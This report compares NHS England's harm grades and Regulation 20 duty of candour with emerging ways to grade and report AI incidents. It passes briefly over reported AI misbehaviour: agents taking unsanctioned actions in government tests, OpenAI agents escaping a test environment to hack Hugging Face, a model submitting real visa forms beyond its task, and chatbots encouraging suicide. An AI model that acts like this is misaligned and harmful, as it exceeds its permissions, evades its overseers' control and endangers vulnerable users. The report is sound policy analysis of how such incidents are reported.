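# NHS harm grades and the duty of candour as a model for classifying and reporting AI incidents

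## What is being compared, and why severity matters

Health providers in England give patient safety incidents harm grades, which record how severe the physical and psychological harm was. When the harm is bad enough, a legal obligation called the duty of candour requires providers to tell the patient what happened, apologise and offer support. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have no shared scale of this kind, although governments increasingly want them to report AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. AI policy also mostly lacks a detailed rule, like the one in English health care, for how bad the harm must be before the organisation responsible has to tell anyone.

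In an invented case, someone talks to a chatbot for hours every night for a month. The conversations grow stranger, the user becomes frightened and stops sleeping, and the distress lasts for five weeks after the last message. Nobody is physically hurt. Does the company that made the model have to tell a regulator, the user, or both that something went wrong? When would either duty begin, if nobody could know on the third day that the distress would last into a fifth week?

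Worse cases than this tend to come to light. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's digest of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, says companion chatbots have figured in cases of teenage suicide and in what some call "AI psychosis". It also says AI incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Those routes may well expose a death, but probably not five weeks of fear and bad sleep. If an unexpected incident in regulated health care had caused the same five weeks of distress, the harm would have passed the 28 days that English law sets for prolonged psychological harm, and the provider would have owed the person an explanation and an apology.

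### What a severity grade is for

Sorting records is the least demanding use of a grade. A body that collects thousands of incidents cannot study each one closely, so analysts use the grade to find the worst, follow trends and look for recurring causes. Incidents that did no harm are worth keeping for this purpose, because a similar incident may cause harm next time. A single wrong grade has little effect, but a habit of grading too low will distort the overall analysis.

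The grade matters more when it decides whether an organisation must report to an authority. One level on the scale then triggers the duty to report, and a wrong grade means the organisation either breaks the law or files an unnecessary report. The person choosing the grade often works for the organisation that would have to file. The grade's importance also depends on what the authority does with the report. The experts at the London meeting left open whether a disclosure should bring automatic regulatory consequences or merely add to a body of evidence. The Future Society warns that reporting rules without enforcement help document incidents faster but don't prevent them.

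A grade can also trigger disclosure to the person harmed, who may need an explanation, an apology or practical help. Unlike statistics and supervision, this use requires an identifiable person. Delay also matters more, because a quarterly summary that is useful to a regulator doesn't help a frightened user.

The same scale can serve all of these purposes, but the same cut-off may not suit each one. A threshold high enough to limit reports to a number the regulator can handle might be unfair to the chatbot user, who could be left with no explanation.

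### The two systems

In the National Health Service (NHS) in England, staff record incidents in a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). They grade physical harm as none, low, moderate, severe or fatal, and psychological harm on the same scale without the fatal grade. The duty of candour is set out separately in Regulation 20, which is enforced by the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator of health and social care providers. The duty applies to notifiable safety incidents, which are unintended or unexpected incidents in regulated care that meet a set threshold of harm, roughly moderate or above. The recording grades and the legal threshold are closely related, but they are not the same test.

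AI incident reporting is newer and patchier. Public registers collect incidents that have already become public. For example, the AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists an incident that began on 26 July 2026, when AI agents reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests by the British government's own testing body. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some developers to report certain serious incidents. Beyond those laws, much depends on companies reporting their own incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the United States government in October about several unintended actions by its models. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately,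 and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

### Hazards, incidents and near misses

The most widely used vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It proposed definitions in 2024, and techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024), a summary from the British technology trade association, sets them out. The definitions first distinguish actual harm, which has occurred, from potential harm, which is the risk that harm will occur. The examples in the right-hand column below apply the terms to chatbots and are not the OECD's.

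| Term | Harm | Definition in brief | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Potential | An event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Tests show that a chatbot encourages delusions; no user has yet come to harm |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | The same, where the plausible result is a serious AI incident or an AI disaster | Tests show that it encourages suicidal users |
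| AI incident | Actual | An event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to listed harms | A user is distressed for weeks |
| Serious AI incident | Actual | The same wording, with its own list of harms | A user dies |
| AI disaster | Actual | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources | Many users fall ill at once and overwhelm local crisis services |

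The harms that make an event an AI incident include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property or the environment. The definition covers harm caused "directly or indirectly", so the model need not be the only cause. This matters for the chatbot user, who may have been lonely or unwell before the first conversation. It is less clear whether weeks of distress count as an injury, but if they do, the case is an AI incident.

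It is probably not a serious incident in the OECD's terms, which are less fine-grained than the clinical grades. An NHS grader has three levels to choose from between no harm and death. The OECD has two classes for actual harm short of a disaster, and their definitions differ only in the harms they list, so the class depends on which harms the second list includes. Five weeks of lost sleep may therefore share a class with an upset that passed in an afternoon. This hardly matters to a body that only wants to count incidents, but it matters a great deal if the class decides whether the company contacts the user.

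A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Most near misses would count as hazards in the OECD's terms, since what nearly went wrong once could plausibly go wrong again. But a hazard can also be an ongoing circumstance, such as a flaw in a model that users could encounter, while a near miss is a past event.

One episode that Anthropic disclosed shows why near misses are awkward for a scale based on harm. According to Hoefer, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page would not load, so the model submitted the real form on the State Department's public website instead. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August. It processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. An NHS-style grader would have to grade the harm as "none", and there was no injured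 person to apologise to. Yet the White House then demanded immediate disclosure. People were alarmed by the model's behaviour, which a harm grade does not describe.

When the harm is psychological, even telling a near miss from an incident can be hard. Suppose a suicidal user gets a reckless answer from a chatbot, closes the window and never comes back. The company has the same log whether that person was unharmed or spent a month in crisis.

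Definitions of an AI incident differ in how much they include. The Future Society separates damage-centred definitions, which cover only tangible and proven harm, from concern-centred ones, which also cover near misses and hazards. Broader definitions capture early warnings but also produce noise. The London participants also disagreed about whether to include deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, such as fraud with deepfakes, and diffuse effects with no single cause, such as rapid job losses from automation. The digest recommends a broad definition with duties that rise with severity, so that reporting is compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses and early warnings. This resembles the clinical approach, though the digest does not specify how long distress must last before it counts as severe, and its recommendations were not a consensus of the participants.

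### The United Kingdom in late 2026

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, found that the government had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. In the Centre's policy paper, *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014, and urged the government not to rely on the news to learn of new harms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would miss several kinds of incident, according to the paper, including failures in highly capable general models, failures in the government's own use of AI, such as a benefit wrongly withdrawn, and misuse for disinformation or biological weapons. It would also miss harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, where users' deep trust and the store of personal data could lead to manipulation or dangerous advice.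 Shaffer Shane gave the example of a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his own life in 2023. Some regulators would collect some incident reports, but Shaffer Shane did not expect these to capture the new harms of frontier AI.

The paper proposed a reporting system for the government's own AI, a survey of regulators and experts to find the most worrying gaps, and department staff to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. Its case for reporting was that it would help the government monitor risks, co-ordinate the response to major incidents and spot early signs of larger harms. Disclosure to the person harmed was not part of that case, even though the companion chatbot was on the list of gaps.

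Two years later the government is far more alert to AI incidents, but developers still have no general duty to report them. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) notes that ministers have not introduced the binding regulation of the most powerful models that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but by mid-October they had not used this power. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms but no single body co-ordinates them, which leaves some people harmed by AI without redress.

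One of the incidents that prompted ministers to act came in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the minister gave Parliament an account of the summer's events. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) stressed that all of them arose in testing or development, and that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The statement put £115 million into two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build the government's capability to respond to incidents with AI agents.

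In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the regime of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that an amendment followed on 19 October, meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents occur, with secondary legislation and consultation to come. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a new clause in the Bill as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The Bill would also widen technology providers' duty to notify customers of significant cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications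 challenges* (2026), and the Commons was considering Lords amendments to it on 24 November. That customer notice is the closest thing in these plans to a duty of candour, but it is triggered by a significant cyber incident, regardless of the user's state of mind.

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Another is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Without one, a reporting duty would have no agreed level at which to start. The committee seems to have had model behaviour chiefly in mind. In September, its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*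 (2026) gave deception, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control may be failing as examples of serious safety incidents.

The chatbot user who had five bad weeks fits none of those examples. The September and October plans focus on cyber security and autonomous agents, and do little about the companion chatbots on the Centre's 2024 list. Whether anyone hears about such a case currently depends largely on the user complaining and the company choosing to act.

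There are three main views on what should make a report compulsory. The first is that AI incidents should be graded much as the NHS grades clinical ones, including for psychological harm, with duties attached to moderate harm and above. The second is that reports should be compulsory only for serious or catastrophic outcomes, such as deaths or major damage, so that authorities can act on what they receive. The third is that the trigger should be dangerous model behaviour, near misses, or rates of harm across a population of users, rather than injury to any one person.

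## How the NHS in England grades harm

NHS staff grade an incident by its actual effect on the patient, regardless of how big the mistake was or how badly things might have gone. Anyone who wants to grade AI incidents the same way needs to know how staff choose a grade and where the official definitions are unclear.

NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines a patient safety incident as something unexpected or unintended that happened, or failed to happen, and that harmed or could have harmed someone receiving healthcare. The definition doesn't require anyone to be at fault, so if a patient falls on a ward and breaks a hip, the fall is an incident even when a review finds no lapse in care. Staff can record an incident that happened at another provider if they are the first to notice it, and they should not lower the harm grade because it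 happened elsewhere.

Most recording is voluntary, but NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service* (2024) makes an exception for records that also fulfil a legal duty, such as notifying the CQC. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026) reports that LFPSE received 804,069 incidents in three months, of which 739,846 had a grade for physical harm. Staff graded 64% of these "none", 30.2% "low", 4.76% "moderate", 0.49% "severe" and 0.56% "fatal". About one graded incident in 17 was moderate or worse.

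### The two scales

The table condenses the official tests for each grade.

| Grade | Physical harm | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | No physical harm | No specific psychological harm, as far as the recorder knows, that would count as low or worse |
| Low | **All of these:** minimal harm, with extra observation or minor treatment; no further healthcare beyond a single GP, community, emergency department or clinic visit; no further treatment beyond dressing changes or short courses of oral medication; no effect on independence; no effect on the success of treatment for existing conditions | **At least one of these:** distress that needs no extra treatment beyond a single visit of the same kind; distress that does not affect normal activities for more than a few days; distress that brings no new mental health diagnosis and no significant deterioration in an existing condition |
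| Moderate | **At least one of these:** healthcare beyond a single visit and beyond dressings or short courses of medication, but with less than two weeks of extra inpatient care and/or less than six months of further treatment, and no immediate life-saving intervention; independence limited for less than six months; an effect on the success of treatment, but without the reduced life expectancy or hastened disability that would make it severe | **At least one of these:** a course of treatment lasting less than six months; an effect on normal activities for more than a few days, but probably not on the ability to live independently for more than six months; a new diagnosis or significant deterioration, with recovery expected within six months |
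| Severe | **At least one of these:** permanent harm; immediate life-saving intervention; a probable reduction in life expectancy; more than two weeks of extra inpatient care and/or more than six months of further treatment; worse or earlier long-term disability from an existing condition; independence limited for six months or more | **At least one of these:** a course of treatment lasting more than six months; an effect on normal activities or independent living for more than six months; a new diagnosis or significant deterioration, with recovery not expected within six months |
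| Fatal | The patient has died and the incident may have contributed, including stillbirth and pregnancy loss | No such grade |

Most of these tests cover likely effects as well as those that have already happened. A recorder can therefore choose "severe" in the first week if the patient will probably need treatment for more than six months. The prediction covers only how the actual harm will develop, so staff must not raise the grade because of a worse harm that the patient escaped.

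The same injury can get different grades in different patients. NHS England's example is a category 3 pressure ulcer, a deep wound caused by lying or sitting too long in one position. If the patient needs three more months of care, the harm is moderate. If the ulcer is on the heel and will probably affect the patient's mobility even after it heals, the harm is severe. Staff can use the ulcer's category as a guide, but they have to grade the harm by its effect on the patient.

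Staff grade pain as physical harm. NHS England accepts that being involved in any incident is unpleasant, but tells staff to choose "none" for psychological harm unless they know of specific distress that meets the test for a higher grade.

### Why psychological harm has its own scale

Under the old National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), staff gave each incident a single grade covering both physical and psychological harm. The short definitions in NHS England's *Degree of harm FAQ* described low harm as needing extra observation or minor treatment, moderate harm as short-term and needing further treatment or a procedure, and severe harm as permanent or long-term. Distress was graded moderate if the patient needed a period of counselling, and severe if it left them unable to return to work or resume normal life.

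Staff were supposed to say in the written description if distress was the reason for the grade. No other field distinguished severe psychological harm from severe physical harm, so an analyst looking for the psychological cases would have had to read the descriptions.

NHS England split the scale after feedback from staff, patients and families. Its analysts call the new psychological field experimental. Its purpose, according to the *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026), is to find out whether organisations need to respond differently to an incident when they consider psychological harm separately. The analysts don't have an answer yet. They left the psychological grades out of that report and out of the figures for January to March 2026 because they had low confidence in them while users were getting used to the field. By March 2026, LFPSE had been running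 for more than four and a half years. The psychological grades are the part of the scheme that matters most for chatbots, but they have less data behind them than the physical grades.

NHS England did not mean to change the thresholds for physical harm. It says the LFPSE wording clarifies the old definitions, particularly the boundaries between low and moderate and between moderate and severe. But some cases seem to change grade. Under the NRLS, staff could treat the need for resuscitation or intensive care as a sign of severe harm, then amend the grade to moderate if the patient recovered fully. In LFPSE, the need for an immediate life-saving intervention is enough for "severe", however well the patient recovers. Some psychological cases seem to get a lower grade than before. The old example of a patient who could not return to work had no time limit, whereas three months off work with distress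 would now usually be moderate.

More incidents now get the higher grades. Moderate physical harm made up 3.0% of incidents when the NRLS was the main system and 5.0% once LFPSE had replaced it. The average monthly number of moderate incidents rose by 89%, and that of fatal incidents by 128%. NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Its possible explanations include staff being new to the system, the loss of checks before each upload, and less interest in recording minor incidents. The new wording may also have contributed. NHS England warns users in its *Data principles* not to treat the two datasets as one continuous series, because the concepts and definitions changed.

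### Rules for choosing a grade

Staff grade actual harm, so if a patient takes the wrong drug and comes to no harm, both grades are "none", even if the same drug could have killed someone else. Both grades are also "none" for a near miss, such as when a patient is invited for the wrong procedure and queries it before attending. In either case staff should describe how they discovered the problem, and for a near miss they should also describe what protected the patient. The question flow that NHS England has published for LFPSE includes a separate question about how concerned the recorder is, so staff can express alarm there.

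Staff choose the first grade on the best information they have and change it when they learn more. The median gap between an incident and its record was 20 days under the NRLS in the year to March 2022, but zero days under LFPSE at the start of 2026. Many staff therefore have to judge on the day whether distress will last for more than a few days or more than six months. When someone amends the record, the software automatically sends the update to the national service.

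NHS England wants every recorder whose incident involved a patient to grade psychological harm, even if the grade is a first guess, because local and national teams use the grades to decide what to look at first. Recorders do not need to make a formal diagnosis or have mental health training. NHS England also considers it good practice to discuss the level of harm with the patient where practical. This is particularly useful for distress, which a nurse may not be able to see.

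National reviewers don't correct the grades. If a grade looks wrong, they can raise it with colleagues, who may contact the organisation and offer advice, but the organisation decides whether to change it. This works better for a system meant for learning than for one that triggers legal duties.

### Deaths and suicides

The psychological scale has no fatal grade, so a death by suicide can be graded "fatal" only on the physical scale, even if the harm that led to it was entirely psychological. Someone searching the psychological grades for the worst outcomes of distress would miss these deaths.

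Staff grade an incident "fatal" when the patient has died and the incident may have contributed, so the grade does not mean that the incident caused the death. They answer a separate question about how much it contributed. If a later review finds that the incident probably had nothing to do with the death, they can lower the grade and explain why. Recording severity separately from cause would be useful for AI incidents, where people may agree that someone died but dispute the chatbot's part in the death.

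Staff in specialist mental health services should record every apparent suicide of a current patient, whether or not they have found a problem with the care. They record the apparent suicide of a former patient only if something suggests that a patient safety incident occurred or may have occurred, such as an inappropriate discharge or a failure of communication. They have to consider that possibility if the death came within six months of discharge or during a new referral. NHS England regards a link as less likely after six months but doesn't rule it out.

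When a patient survives self-harm, staff record it only if they see signs of a patient safety incident or need to find out whether there was one, even for a current patient. For a death from drugs or alcohol, signs of suicide are enough if the person was a current patient, but for a former patient there must be signs of an incident in their care.

A coroner decides whether a death was legally suicide, but staff can record a death as suspected self-harm without waiting for that decision. They should include any details that bear on how likely self-harm is. But NHS England does not want mental health services to report every unexpected death merely because nobody has yet ruled out suicide. The old NRLS guidance explained that large numbers of reports about natural deaths would make it much harder to find the deaths the health service could learn from.

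### Where the definitions misfire

The two scales do not always give parallel results, although NHS England says it mirrored their language to make them easier to use.

Extra time in hospital can raise the grade for physical harm but not for psychological harm. For example, a patient kept in hospital for three extra weeks by a surgical error has suffered severe physical harm, even if she recovers completely, because she needed more than two weeks of additional inpatient care. A second patient might be wrongly told that he has a fatal illness, spend three weeks on a psychiatric ward because of the distress, and recover after four months. His psychological harm would be only moderate, because he needed less than six months of treatment and recovered within six months.

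This difference has no obvious clinical reason. Three weeks on a psychiatric ward may disrupt someone's life at least as much as three weeks on a surgical ward.

Another problem is that the definition of "low" can overlap with that of "moderate", because each grade requires only one of its tests to be met. Suppose a mistake in hospital care caused the same five weeks of fear and bad sleep that the invented chatbot user went through. The patient sees a GP once, receives no diagnosis and misses two weeks of work. The harm fits "low" because one visit was enough and there was no new diagnosis. It also fits "moderate" because the distress affected normal activities for more than a few days.

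If the same person stayed off work for seven months and still had no diagnosis or course of treatment, the case would meet one test each for "low", "moderate" and "severe".

The physical scale avoids the first of these overlaps by requiring all five conditions for "low". A patient who needs a second clinic visit fails one of them, so the harm is graded "moderate". If "low" psychological harm also required all of its conditions, the overlap with the higher grades would largely disappear. Most recorders would presumably choose the highest grade that fits, as NHS England tells them to do for a patient with several pressure ulcers from the same cause. But NHS England states no such rule for psychological harm, so a developer who copied the scale word for word could in good faith grade five weeks of distress as "low".

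The psychological scale also jumps from "a few days" to six months, with no boundary near the 28 days in Regulation 20.

### Incidents with many patients, or none

LFPSE lets staff enter up to ten patients for a single incident, with a physical and a psychological harm grade for each. If the incident affected more than ten, staff need to enter details only for the patient who suffered the most serious single harm, whether physical or psychological. They can describe the other effects and give the number of patients in the written account.

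This saves staff a lot of typing, but detail drops abruptly once an incident involves more than ten patients. An incident with ten patients can produce 20 grades, while an incident with 11 may produce only two. One severe harm and 30 low ones would look the same in the graded fields as 31 severe harms. The published statistics simplify further by taking the highest physical grade for each incident, so the 3,611 severe incidents at the start of 2026 are not a count of severely harmed people.

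Titcombe, the chief executive of Patient Safety Watch, relays reports in its newsletter that at least 40 children are believed to have suffered harm from delays and failings in hearing services at Bedfordshire Hospitals. If staff had entered these cases as one incident, the rule would have required a grade for only one child. If the same rule applied to a chatbot with millions of users, nearly everyone affected by an incident could appear only in the written description.

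Some incidents involve no patient. For example, staff may find that a medicine has been stored badly before anyone selects it for a patient, or the oxygen supply may fail in an empty ward. Staff have nobody's harm to grade, so they enter zero for the number of patients. NHS England then asks them whether the problem creates a risk of severe harm or death within two weeks. If it does, staff say which groups of patients may be most at risk. The national team uses the answers to decide which problems to review urgently. NHS England accepts that the answers are subjective and speculative.

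This is the only question that asks staff to speculate about harm that hasn't happened, and NHS England keeps it separate from the harm grades. It covers only risks that are both grave and imminent, which excludes a fault likely to kill someone next year or one likely to cause moderate distress tomorrow.

LFPSE originally also had a separate record type for risks. NHS England's *What kind of event do you want to record?*, a page of the online form, describes these as problems that may arise in future but have not yet posed a direct risk to any particular patient. Another type, called an outcome, was for an unexpectedly poor result when nobody yet knew whether an incident had contributed.

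Neither type caught on widely. In 2022 NHS England let trusts ask their software suppliers to switch both types off while it explored their use, which the charity Patient Safety Learning welcomed. The form now carries a notice that their mandatory use is suspended, and the current guidance defines only incidents and good care. Some organisations still use the risk type, which includes a question about imminent severe harm or death. They submitted 9,230 risk records in the first quarter of 2026. In the same quarter LFPSE received 64,223 reports of incidents that probably involved no patients. Staff seem to find it easier to report something that has gone wrong than to report a risk.

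### AI tools used in care

The guidance now covers AI explicitly. Staff should record a problem with software, data, automation or AI if it affects, or could affect, clinical decisions or the delivery of care. NHS England's examples include incorrect outputs, faults in systems that support clinical decisions and problems with the use of AI tools. Staff should also record when the records system goes down and they switch to backup procedures, even if no patient was harmed.

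For all of these, recorders tick a box for IT systems and software. Follow-up questions cover the kind of system, who made it, which version was running and whether anyone has told the supplier. Version numbers are particularly valuable for AI because a supplier can update a model and change its behaviour without renaming the product.

RLDatix's *AI and Patient Safety* reports a complaint that LFPSE files AI incidents only as generic "IT issues". RLDatix sells software for recording incidents, so it has a commercial interest, but the complaint is partly justified. A recorder ticks the same box for an AI tool that invents a diagnosis as for a computer that won't switch on, so anyone counting AI incidents would have to rely on the follow-up answers and the written descriptions.

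A recent case shows how the grades would apply. *Everything posted by Mark Hughes*, a feed of patient safety news, summarises an August 2026 Guardian article about AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write notes for the doctor. One scribe wrongly recorded that a woman had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that can lead to multiple sclerosis, although her scan had shown "null demyelination". The woman, who worked in the NHS, queried the record and the hospital corrected it, but the mistake left her badly shaken.

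Nothing in that account suggests physical harm, so the physical grade would probably be "none". The psychological grade would depend on what happened afterwards, even though the software error would be the same. If she felt better within a few days and needed no treatment, the grade would be low. If she was too upset to carry on her normal life for a fortnight, it would be moderate, and the hospital would have to consider the duty of candour.

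Staff may leave many such incidents unrecorded. Respondents to a national commission on AI in healthcare described under-reporting, inconsistent reporting and a lack of awareness of existing schemes, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report* summarises an evidence review for the same commission, which found that AI in healthcare can cause psychological and system-wide harm as well as physical injury, and that no single existing framework fully meets regulators' needs.

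LFPSE also covers only people receiving healthcare. It includes a patient frightened by a hospital's AI tool but not someone distressed by a companion chatbot at home, even if that person's distress is as severe and lasts longer.

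## When a grade triggers the duty of candour or a report to the regulator

When a nurse grades an incident in LFPSE, the record goes to a national database, and the patient may never learn that it exists. If the harm is serious enough, the provider can also have two separate legal duties. Regulation 20, the duty of candour, requires it to tell the patient, and the CQC's registration regulations require it to tell the regulator. People easily confuse these duties, partly because the law uses "notify" for both.

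### Telling the patient and telling the regulator

The duty to tell the regulator is older than the duty to tell patients and covers more kinds of event. CQC's *Duty of Candour* (2014), a letter to the experts reviewing the threshold for the new duty to patients, reproduces the notification rules as they stood that January. Providers had to notify the CQC without delay when a patient died during care or because of it, although NHS bodies did not have to report deaths that the illness would have caused even with appropriate treatment. They also had to report injuries that led to lasting impairment, prolonged pain, prolonged psychological harm or a shorter life. Other notifiable events included allegations of abuse, incidents that the police were investigating, and events that threatened the provider's ability to run the service safely, such as a shortage of qualified staff.

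Several of these apply even when no patient is injured. A care home with too few nurses on a night shift might have to tell the CQC even if no resident was harmed, but Regulation 20 would not require it to apologise to anyone.

Regulation 18 of the registration regulations covers incidents other than deaths. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that NHS trusts can meet their obligation under it by recording the incident in LFPSE, so they don't have to report it twice. Someone from the trust must still tell the patient about the incident in person.

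### From Mid Staffordshire to a legal threshold

Until 2014 no law obliged care providers in England to tell patients or families about harm. The parents of a boy called Robbie Powell took their case through the British courts to the European Court of Human Rights, and CQC's 2022 guidance *Regulation 20* credits them with exposing this gap in the law. The scandal at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust led the government to close the gap. Robert Francis, who chaired the public inquiry into the trust's failings, described in 2013 "an institutional instinct which, under pressure, will prefer concealment".

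The Department of Health's *Introducing the Statutory Duty of Candour* (2014) lists the Francis inquiry's recommendations, which included a duty on organisations to tell patients, a duty on professionals to tell their employers, and criminal offences for individuals who obstructed disclosure or misled patients. The government accepted the duty on organisations but declined to create new offences for individuals, leaving their conduct to the professional regulators. The 2013 Berwick Review of patient safety had warned that an automatic duty to tell patients about every error or near miss would produce defensive paperwork and take staff away from care.

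The threshold therefore had to fall somewhere between a near miss and death. In December 2013 the CQC's board heard that a duty limited to death and severe harm would cover about 11,000 incidents a year, and that adding moderate harm would raise this to as many as 100,000. The board chose to include moderate harm. The CQC noted that "severe" harm in the NRLS meant permanent harm, so a patient who suffered badly for months and then recovered would count only as moderate. It thought its enforcement work might grow tenfold or more, but did not want this to decide the threshold.

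Sir David Dalton and Norman Williams, the experts who led the review, also recommended that moderate harm trigger the duty, and added prolonged psychological harm as a separate category. The duty took effect for NHS trusts in November 2014 and for all other registered providers in April 2015, according to the government's *Duty of candour review*.

The 28-day threshold probably came from the 2009 rules on notifying the CQC. The CQC told the reviewers that it had wanted those rules to cover serious harm that was not permanent, such as psychological harm lasting more than 28 days, but it gave no clinical reason for the number. If an AI incident scheme borrows the 28-day test, its threshold may rest more on administrative convenience than on evidence about how distress develops.

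### Which incidents qualify

CQC's *Notifiable safety incidents* explains that an incident is notifiable only if it meets three criteria. It must have been unintended or unexpected, it must have happened while the provider was carrying out an activity that the CQC regulates, and the harm must, in the reasonable opinion of a healthcare professional, reach the threshold for that type of provider.

"Unintended or unexpected" describes the care, not its result. In one of the CQC's worked examples, an elderly woman's heart bypass goes to plan, but she has a large stroke during the operation and dies. Her death is not a notifiable safety incident. But a known complication can still be notifiable. The charity Patient Safety Learning compares two cases with the same harm, and only the second is notifiable, because staff failed to give preventive treatment that a doctor had prescribed. The patient's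 consent to the procedure doesn't affect whether an incident is notifiable.

An incident can be notifiable even when nobody is at fault. In another of the CQC's examples, a dentist wears latex gloves to examine a child whose latex allergy nobody knew about. The child has a very severe reaction, goes to hospital and recovers fully. The CQC treats this as notifiable and stresses that the dentist did nothing wrong.

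The CQC's bypass and latex glove examples are hard to reconcile. In both cases the staff did what they meant to do and the patient's body reacted badly, yet the CQC calls the allergic reaction an unexpected event and the stroke an outcome. The most likely explanation is that surgeons know some bypass patients will have strokes, whereas nobody foresaw the child's reaction. If so, a provider that knows its risks well has fewer incidents to disclose. This reading would also favour an AI developer whose chatbot answered as designed but left someone frightened for a month, especially if the company had already warned publicly that this could happen.

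The second criterion is broad within health and social care. A resident's fall in a care home can qualify even if the resident was alone, because accommodation is part of the regulated service. The duty also covers incidents that a provider discovers much later, in a review of old cases or a large recall of patients. If several providers contributed to the harm, each has its own responsibilities. A provider that discovers another provider's incident must inform that provider and be open with the patient, but the provider where the incident happened carries out the formal procedure. AI products would need a similar rule, since one company often builds a chatbot on a model that another company trained.

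A healthcare professional judges the harm, so the patient's own view isn't decisive. The professional's opinion has to be reasonable, which gives the CQC grounds to challenge one that seems chosen to suit the provider. But Regulation 20 doesn't bar the professional from being an employee of the provider, or even the person who made the mistake.

### Different thresholds for different providers

The thresholds vary because the government matched them to the reporting systems that providers already used. NHS trusts got a threshold based on the NRLS grades, while other providers, including care homes, dentists and GPs, got one based on the CQC's notification rules. The table condenses the text in the CQC's *Regulation 20*.

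| | NHS trusts | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Relates directly to the incident and not to the natural course of an illness | Same |
| Lasting physical harm | Permanent loss of bodily or mental function | Impairment for at least 28 days, a change to the structure of the body, or a shorter life expectancy |
| Temporary physical harm | Significant harm that also requires a moderate increase in treatment, such as readmission or extra time in hospital | Pain for at least 28 days, or an injury that needs treatment to prevent death or one of the other listed outcomes |
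| Psychological harm | At least 28 days | Same |
| Harm that has not yet appeared | Included if the incident "could result in" it | No general provision, though some tests cover how long harm is likely to last |

The same injury can therefore trigger the duty at a private clinic but not at an NHS trust. Suppose a patient has five weeks of pain after an operation but needs no further treatment. A private clinic would have to follow the formal duty of candour procedure, because the pain has lasted at least 28 days. An NHS trust probably would not, because "moderate harm" in Regulation 20 requires an increase in treatment as well as significant harm. For the same reason, an unplanned return to the operating theatre at an NHS hospital doesn't trigger the duty unless the harm is also significant.

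The phrase "could result in" covers harm that isn't apparent at the time and may emerge later. The CQC says it does not cover near misses.

### The 28-day test

Psychological harm is the only kind of non-fatal harm with the same threshold for every provider. It must be prolonged, which means that the patient has experienced it, or is likely to, for a continuous period of at least 28 days. Regulation 20 sets no minimum intensity, and a patient does not need a diagnosis, treatment or time off work to meet the threshold.

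In the CQC's example, a woman felt pain during a planned caesarean because her epidural line was not delivering enough anaesthetic. She then had severe anxiety and depression for more than 28 days, so the hospital had to follow the full duty of candour procedure.

The words "likely to" in the definition mean that the duty can start before anyone is sure how long the distress will last. It starts when a professional reasonably expects the distress to continue for 28 days. If the professional wrongly expects a quick recovery, the duty starts once the provider becomes aware that the harm has lasted or will last that long, which the provider will only find out if someone stays in touch with the patient. The definition also requires the period to be "continuous", so a person who has three bad weeks, recovers for one and then relapses may never reach 28 days in a row.

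### What the provider has to do

The procedure must begin as soon as reasonably practicable after the provider becomes aware of the incident. Regulation 20 gives no deadline in days. A representative of the provider must then:

1. tell the patient in person that the incident has happened;
2. give a true account of all the facts that the provider knows by that date;
3. explain what further enquiries the provider thinks appropriate;
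4. apologise;
5. follow up in writing with the account, details of the enquiries, their results and another apology.

The provider must keep a secure written record and copies of its letters. Fulfilling the duty may take months because the enquiries may take that long. The 2014 consultation proposed that providers agree the further enquiries with the patient where possible, but the final version only requires them to explain their plans.

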